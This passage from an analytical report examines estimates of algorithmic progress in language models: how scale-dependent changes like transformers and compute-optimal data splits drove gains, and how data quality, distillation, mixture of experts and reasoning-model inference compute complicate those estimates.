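| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |
| 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 1,200 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²² | 4,400 |

These values are approximate because the published parameters are rounded. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5, while the rounded parameters give 6.8 and 25. Rounding an exponent to three decimal places can alone change a compute estimate by 20% to 30%.

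The other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested hardly affected the scaling exponent. Transformers trained with SGD improved with scale about as fast as those trained with AdamW, and the Retro Transformer's exponent is close to the modern Transformer's. They therefore treated the gains from these changes as the same at every scale.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data, and it required no new architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to small models, uncounted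 parameters, and a warm-up period that wasn't shortened for shorter training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the correction was worth. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula is true, used it to predict the loss of a model that follows the older advice, and worked out how much compute a model with the best split would need to match it. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

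M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738 × C^(−0.2482) + 20.34 × C^(−0.0756))^6.512.

The expression in brackets is the reducible loss under the older advice. Its first term is the penalty for too few parameters, and its second is the penalty for too little data. The table shows the two splits and the resulting gain.

| Compute (FLOP) | Older advice | Best split by the formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
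| 10¹⁹ | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 6 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recommendations nearly coincide, so the correction saves almost no compute. Above that, they diverge, and the older advice recommends ever larger models with too little data. The formula's published constants favour even more data than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Below 10¹⁹ FLOP the older advice recommends models that are too small, and the gain from the correction rises again, to about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

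Gundlach and colleagues also give a shortcut for large training runs, M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508, which leaves out the parameter penalty. They suggest using it from roughly 10²³ FLOP, but at that scale it gives a gain of 3.0 where the full formula gives 7.3. The omitted penalty is still about 13% of the bracket there, and raising the bracket to the power of 6.5 greatly magnifies the error.

The calculation also assumes that developers followed the old published advice and then switched to the new. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developers chose the split, so the historical gain may have been smaller than calculated.

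### Rebuilding the total

To compare their results with Ho and colleagues' estimate, Gundlach and colleagues needed to know how much compute developers were using each year. They took the trend for notable AI models, whose training compute grew about 4.1 times a year and reached 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. At that scale their extrapolation gives these gains:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share on a log scale |
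|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the older advice | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each change's share of the progress is calculated on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally regardless of order. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress.

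The total gain of 3,360 times is about a seventh of Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small unlisted innovations could explain the difference, or that their exponents are slightly off. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the total gain averages 2.1 times a year. That rate depends on a fairly arbitrary starting date, because the reconstruction includes no improvement older than the transformer. Counted from 2017, when the transformer was introduced, the same gain averages 3.9 times a year.

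Ho's essay for Epoch AI and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* both quote higher totals, above 20,000. These come from an earlier version of the paper and cover progress up to about 2025.

The total also depends on which model is assumed to use 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of the older method's compute, but their total fits the curves only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute. On the rounded curves, an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Retro Transformer trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a gain of 1,400. That is close to the 1,309 they report for the two scale-dependent changes together. If the LSTM used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain would be about 230. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The larger is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 transformer.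 The smaller is the factor by which a developer training an LSTM on a 2023 compute budget could cut its compute by switching to the transformer.

If the reconstruction is right, growth in compute explains much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions. Once the transformer existed, each increase in scale widened its lead over the LSTM. With compute growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, the measured gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year without any new ideas. Compared with an ordinary transformer of the same period, the same models show no gain beyond a constant factor.

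Developers with small budgets benefited far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut compute requirements only about 20-fold. By comparison, Moore's law, the trend of improvement in computer chips, would have made hardware 32 times more efficient over ten years.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM run about 10¹⁷, by the 6ND formula. Extending the transformer curve to 2023 means extrapolating almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The LSTM curve has to be extended to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond its largest run. Even the 29-fold gain reported for the experiments requires extending the LSTM curve to about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In his essay, Ho called the extrapolation heroic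 and pointed out that scale-dependence might itself depend on scale, so slopes that differ below 10¹⁸ FLOP could converge above it.

A small error in slope has a large effect over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the LSTM's predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP equal to its measured loss. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years. Changing the exponent without this anchor gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million, but that test is too harsh because the altered curves no longer pass through the data. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

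A 25% error is much larger than the statistical uncertainty of the fits, which is at most 0.001 in each exponent. Gundlach and colleagues expect the main errors to come from the assumed irreducible loss, the choice of training text and how well they tuned the models. Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 made much less difference than varying the slope.

The estimated total also depends on the assumption that later changes to the transformer are equally valuable at every scale. The exponents of the Retro and modern transformers are close, but they differ by more than the statistical error. Extending the modern curve to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a gain over LSTMs of about 3,600, and the factor of 2 for mixture of experts raises this to about 7,000, twice the published total. The reconstruction is therefore good evidence that scale-dependence could explain most of the measured progress,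 but the total is uncertain by a factor of several.

### Tuning and the choice of baseline

A difference in slope can also come from uneven tuning. If researchers know how to tune a transformer as it grows but not an LSTM, the LSTM will fall further behind at larger sizes for reasons unrelated to its design.

This has happened with optimizers, the rules that turn prediction errors into parameter adjustments. AdamW, the standard optimizer, scales the adjustment of each parameter separately, while newer ones such as Muon and SOAP treat whole blocks of parameters together. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested ten optimizers and found that the newer kind's advantage over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers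 Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) got a different result by changing how the learning rate and a related setting varied with model size. The newer optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when these settings were scaled correctly, but quickly lost it when they were not. Slightly poor tuning can distort such a comparison, because a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute when the scaling exponent is 0.05.

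Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM with some care to make the comparison fair. They used short trial runs to find the best learning rate at 11 sizes for each design, then fitted a rule for how it should change with size. They used one layer because two layers did worse at every scale, and they removed dropout, an older technique against overfitting, because the LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. But they kept other settings fixed and found very little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, so they accept that better settings might narrow the gap. The transformer result is more secure because its exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in an independent study by Porian and colleagues using the same tokenizer.

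Some outside work also supports the difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who found in 2021 that transformer models of speech improved faster with scale than LSTM models. But Gundlach and colleagues also cite studies that found little difference in slope between architectures.

The result applies to the LSTMs that researchers used before 2017. Later recurrent models, which also read text in order and carry a memory forward, can scale much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs of between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss for the same compute throughout that range. Part of their advantage comes from long passages, where a transformer's attention requires much more compute than an xLSTM's memory. Gundlach and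 colleagues left xLSTM out because they were reconstructing history. But its performance suggests that the LSTM's shallow slope came from one old design and the way researchers trained it, so a different baseline could have produced a much smaller gain.

### Tests of individual changes at two sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already divided improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. They wanted to know whether limits on access to advanced chips would stop progress in algorithms.

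Sanderson and colleagues first estimated the transformer's gain from published results. In machine translation, the original transformer did better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP than an ensemble of older models did with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of at least 23 times. A larger transformer matched another ensemble with about a fiftieth of the compute. They therefore put the gain at 20 to 50 times. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated gain of about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute is somewhat higher, and Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 60 times lies between the two. These comparisons support a large gain in 2017, but none shows how the gain changes with scale.

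Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models of two sizes, each for 50,000 steps, and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model. Multi-query attention shares some of the attention mechanism's calculations to save memory, and sparse attention uses only some earlier tokens. The researchers expected these two changes to help only at large scale and the others to help at both sizes.

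| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, which fits the prediction. The supposedly compute-independent changes fit it less well, because their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. On these figures, their value depends on scale too.

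The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower minimum loss than the unmodified model within the same number of steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, but the reported values are 0.93 and 0.96. The experiment tested only two sizes, about a factor of two apart, so it is weak evidence about how the gains change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' runs cover a much wider range.

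### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer is split into many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters than a dense model, which has no experts, while using hardly any more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues used earlier comparisons to assign mixture of experts a twofold efficiency gain at every scale. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this understates how much progress depends on scale, citing two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with scale.

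Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. In 2022 Clark and colleagues found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow, and that dense models eventually overtake them. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) attributes this result to training every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little data for the larger ones. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), based on more than 280 training runs, explains the reversal by two opposing effects. Experts help less as models grow if the amount of data is fixed, but they help more as data increases if the model size is fixed. When developers choose the best model size and amount of data for each compute budget, the second effect is stronger, so the saving grows with scale.

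Krajewski and colleagues also varied the size of the experts. Earlier designs had made each expert as large as the part of the layer it replaced, but they found that smaller, more numerous experts almost always did better. From more than 100 runs, they estimated that the best mixture-of-experts model trained on 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. They predicted a gain of more than 40 times beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. This prediction is uncertain because that scale is at least 1,000 times larger than any of their runs, and because they estimated the irreducible loss at 0.47, far below the 1.7 to 2.0 that other researchers found.

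The other study Forethought names, *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested its prediction closer to the scale in question. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and measured efficiency leverage, their term for the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model. This gain rose with the compute budget and with the share of experts left idle for each token. Their fitted formula predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token.

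Tian and colleagues then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, with about a seventh of the compute. This single comparison confirms the gain at that scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the smaller runs.

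Both studies find that the gain grows slowly, though they differ on its size. In Krajewski and colleagues' study, it doubles over five orders of magnitude of compute, or grows about 15% with each tenfold increase. Tian and colleagues' fitted constants imply growth of about 25% per tenfold increase for the configuration they tested. By comparison, the transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants rather than its exponents, in which case the gain would hardly depend on scale.

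If Gundlach and colleagues had used a gain of 7 instead of 2, their total for 2023 would have been about 12,000, much closer to Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Scale-dependent changes would have accounted for about 97% of that new total. But Tian and colleagues measured a design from 2025, and few developers could have had the full benefit by 2023, so the correction mostly applies to the years after the reconstruction ends.

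### Why successful improvements tend to need scale

This evidence all comes from methods that developers chose to keep while their compute budgets were growing quickly. In the appendix to their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggest that the growth in compute may be the reason. Developers who expect ten times more compute next year look for methods that will work well at that scale, and have little reason to refine methods for small runs. With a fixed budget, they might have found improvements suited to it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments therefore show that the improvements developers adopted depend on scale, but can't show that all improvements must depend on it.

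Larger training runs also cannot explain progress in a period when runs hardly grew. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely cause.

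## Data, distillation and post-training in the measured gains

Much of the residual may come from better training data. Some comes from help that a count of training compute leaves out, such as a larger model used as a teacher or extra computation when the model answers. Calling the whole residual "algorithmic progress" therefore gives too much credit to better designs and training methods.

### The case for better data

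In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that the best argument for the importance of data comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge would divide progress into compute, algorithms and data rather than into compute and a remainder. His argument starts from how little model designs have changed. Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same architecture as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but performs far better.

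The training data changed much more. Early developers used mostly uncurated web pages. Later ones filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write worked solutions, and have other models write synthetic text that teaches the skills they want. Llama 2 may still know more about obscure web forums, but few benchmarks test this knowledge. Developers also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

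Spending is weak evidence, though, because AI companies seem to spend much more on researchers and compute for experiments. Ho is doubtful because some of the studies that find very fast software progress tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on another model's outputs, so these techniques can't explain the speed those studies found.

The argument also fits some measures of progress better than others. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction left only a small factor unexplained over eleven years (about three in an early version of the paper, about seven in a later one). Alex Fogelson, one of its authors, warns against concluding from this that data mattered little. The gains are measured in loss, and the link between loss and performance on practical tasks is poorly understood. Training on thousands of worked maths problems can raise a model's score on a maths test without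 making it much better at predicting newspaper text.

Published models seldom show which explanation is right. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of their compute. DeepMind may have had better methods, but it also had about 20 times as much text from books.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

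A direct test is to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did this for 2019 to 2025, using one public recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public dataset for each year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

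The researchers used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best split between parameters and data for each. Losses are hard to compare between models trained on different kinds of text, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

| Change between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
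| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 | about 15 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 1.88 | 44 |

Better data helped about three times as much as better recipes. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, as the experimenters say, but only in their effect on scores. The experimenters trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. Without repeat runs, the other 12% could be noise or a real interaction between recipe and dataset.

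Compute savings combined less neatly. The measured joint gain was 15-fold, a third of the 44-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. If the 12-fold gain from data applies to the 2019 recipe, adding the 2025 recipe cut the required compute by only a further factor of 1.25. The small scale of the run may be one reason. A model with both improvements reaches the 2019 score with about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a new recipe may help less at that scale than at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall in their ablations.

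The joint gain of 1.57 a year is also far below the usual estimate of 3, and the experimenters give several reasons why they may have missed part of the progress. All their models used the same tokenizer and the same modest context length, so the experiments could not detect improvements in either. Much research on model design is meant to keep very large training runs stable and within chip memory, which saves no compute in a small run. The experimenters also tuned the learning rates only partially, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

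The results also depended on the choice of benchmarks and datasets. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, court opinions and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such texts help little with the benchmarks' easy questions in everyday English. The experiment left out synthetic data and new material from human experts, which are central to Millidge's argument.

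Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also attributes more of the gain to data than to learning algorithms, based on a rough cost calculation. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show that a large contribution from data is plausible but don't measure it.

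### Data filtering in larger training runs

Small models may benefit more from clean data than large ones do. They can store little, so useless pages take up capacity that better pages could have used, while a large model has room for both. Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset, which matters more as training runs grow. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered dataset, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

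In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering stops helping altogether. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2%. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times if necessary, and measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections of text.

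The unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. With the smallest model, the unfiltered sample never matched four of the five filtered versions, but with models of at least 330 million parameters, it outperformed all five after enough training.

Large models benefited even from shuffled text. Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages to the training data, with the words of each page in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled pages. The pages may help because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together.

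The compute needed before filtering stops helping rises quickly with the amount of text available. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over an unfiltered 670-million-token sample to outperform a model trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter. With a 10-billion-token sample, it needed about ten passes. Extending this trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current runs. By the 6ND formula, the ten-pass run took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the prediction extrapolates roughly nine orders of magnitude beyond it.

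Filtering therefore still helps at present scales, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to remain important wherever compute is scarce. For example, *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. When the number of training tokens is fixed and there are plenty of pages to choose from, a developer gains by choosing better pages. The drawback of filtering appears when the developer has enough compute to use the pages it discarded.

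The gain from filtering shrinks as training compute grows, while the transformer's gain over the LSTM increases. The 12-fold gain from data at 10¹⁹ FLOP therefore probably overstates what the same filters would save in a leading model's training run. This doesn't apply to expert-written or synthetic data, which add material rather than remove it.

Filtering also relies on a limited supply of existing data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that better data may account for much of the measured efficiency gain, but notes that developers have mostly improved data by drawing on what people already know or have built. Once the data match the best human experts' work, developers would have to create something better, which is harder. But data in some fields are already close to that level. If progress in those fields has not slowed, as Forethought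 thinks plausible, the obstacle may be small.

### Whether to count the teacher

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) helps train a smaller one (the student). Ordinary training gives the student only the token that came next in the text. The teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information, so the student can reach a given loss with much less training compute of its own.

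DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Ho cites in his essay for Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. If the two models are treated as equally capable, compute efficiency improved about 33-fold. But if the teacher's training is included, the total is 103% of BERT's compute and the gain disappears. Analysts usually count only the student's compute, so distillation appears in their estimates as a large improvement in software.

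Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, wrote the full cost as a formula. With the usual approximation of 2 operations per parameter for each token a model reads, it is

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T.

Training a student with N_S parameters on D_S tokens takes 6 × N_S × D_S floating-point operations. Training a teacher with N_T parameters on D_T tokens takes 6 × N_T × D_T, and running the teacher on the student's text to produce probabilities takes another 2 × N_T × D_S. An analyst can leave out either or both of the teacher's terms.

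Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student with 7 billion parameters is distilled on 1 trillion tokens from a teacher with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ordinary training would need 5 trillion tokens, or 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, to make the same small model equally good.

| Compute counted | Total (FLOP) | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.2 × 10²² | 5.0 |
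| Student's training and teacher's probabilities | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 6.3 × 10²³ | 0.33 |
| All three | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.27 |
| All three, with the teacher's costs shared among 20 students | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.7 |

The same student is five times as efficient as an ordinary model if the teacher's compute is left out, and almost four times less efficient if it is counted. If the student came out a year after the ordinary model, the threshold method would show software progress of 5 times a year. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them to train 20 students, dividing the teacher's compute among them leaves a real saving of 2.7 times.

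Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law. According to this law, if the teacher's training counts toward the total compute, ordinary training always gives a single student a lower loss than distillation. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and even then ordinary training catches up when the student is trained with enough compute. A better teacher can also produce a worse student if the gap in ability between them is too large.

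Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company that can use the outputs of a model with some capability needs only the student's compute to copy it, so a forecast of how soon such capabilities will spread can reasonably leave out the teacher. But distillation does little to help a developer train a better leading model on the same budget if it has no stronger teacher to learn from. A forecaster who multiplies frontier training compute by a gain that comes partly from distillation will therefore overestimate how much frontier models will improve.

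Synthetic data raises the same problem, because a model has to generate the text and the developer may throw much of it away. Separating one model's compute from another's can be difficult even when the model is well documented. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on an earlier model, V3, but V3 had learned partly from a version of R1 built on a still older model, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) points out. Any estimate of the compute R1 took therefore depends on how far back it counts.

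### Early estimates for post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the gains from post-training techniques and from techniques that need no training, such as better instructions to the model. Many of their estimates are lower limits. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold. Toolformer showed no significant gain in translation.

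| Technique | Gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and choosing the best | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |
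| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5x and needed less than 1% of the original training compute. The gains are hard to add up because each applies to particular tasks. Davidson and colleagues did not know how large the combined gain would be or how the techniques' value would change with scale. The 2.5% for learning from a larger model covers only the extra training and again excludes the larger model's own compute. Two of the techniques save training compute by using far more compute for every answer.

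### Reasoning models and longer answers

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, to work through a problem at length before answering. Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ho and Arden Berg estimated the resulting gain in compute efficiency. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a non-reasoning model would need to match o1, then divided that by the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, the model they assumed o1 was based on.

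On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

The curve is a weak point because newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so some of the progress it shows came from software rather than compute. It therefore underestimates the extra compute needed to match o1, which makes the gain from reasoning look too small. The pairs are also uncertain because OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed which model each reasoning model started from.

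A larger problem is that reasoning models write much longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, and the extended mode produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg compared both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and concluded that the training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

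In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that this overstates the benefit of the training. Even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths to estimate its score with answers as short as the older model's. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the benefit of training alone.

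| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares are in percentage points, while Ho and Berg's are in equivalent compute, so the two results are not directly comparable. Ord's comparison also uses only one pair of models. As Ord acknowledges, the training teaches the model to make good use of a long answer. Without it, many more tokens might have added little. Part of the improvement needs both the training and the extra tokens, and any division between them has to assign that part to one or the other.

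Training compute excludes the compute used to generate answers, which can exceed the compute saved in training. Suppose that a reasoning model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, performs as well as an ordinary model with 316 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 10, and the developer has saved 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the reasoning model generates 20,000 tokens per answer, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, while the ordinary model generates 1,000 tokens and uses about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. After about 27 billion answers, the reasoning model has used more compute in total. A company that answers a billion questions a day would reach that point in less than a month, though the saving is still real for a researcher who wants to know whether a capability is possible.

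A long answer isn't always a sign of inefficiency, however. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost of an AI's answer with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. A model that can do a week's work will use more tokens than an earlier one that could do only an hour's work. If both models cost the same small fraction of what a person would, the improvement didn't come from spending more on each unit of work. By that standard, Ord's token totals aren't enough to determine how much efficiency has improved. His objection still applies to a fixed set of test questions, where the tasks stay the same.

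### Yearly rates and the link with pretraining

Estimates for individual techniques don't give a yearly rate. To measure one, researchers would need the post-training compute of many models, which developers seldom publish. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year without explaining it. Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI put software progress at about 10 times a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. This is his personal judgement, and he said it might change from day to day. MIRI's range of 16 to 60 times a year also includes post-training, so it isn't directly comparable with the usual estimate of 3, which covers only pretraining.

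Early gains from reinforcement learning may also be a poor guide to later ones. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared OpenAI's reasoning models and found that 100 times more compute per answer improved performance about as much as 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Developers could make such large increases at first because they had started with very little reinforcement learning compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, another 100-fold increase is impractical.

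Its value also depends on the pretraining that comes before it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move and small models are good enough to learn from. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. In the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved, R, followed

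R = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C / C₀),

where C is the compute for reinforcement learning and R₀ is the result at a reference amount C₀. Each tenfold increase in that compute adds B to the result. B was larger for models with more pretraining, and rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics when Shen and colleagues varied its pretraining from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

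The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changed with total compute. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. These results are for one attempt per puzzle. When the models had 16 attempts and needed only one success, reinforcement learning helped the larger models very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

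The models were small, and the formula covers only the early part of reinforcement learning, before improvement levels off. Still, the experiment is a reason not to estimate separate gains for pretraining and post-training and then multiply them. Better pretraining raises the gain from reinforcement learning even if the post-training method stays the same. If Shen and colleagues had tested a post-training method only on their weakest pretrained models, it would have seemed less valuable than it was on the strongest.

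## Is effective compute a sound unit for comparing models?

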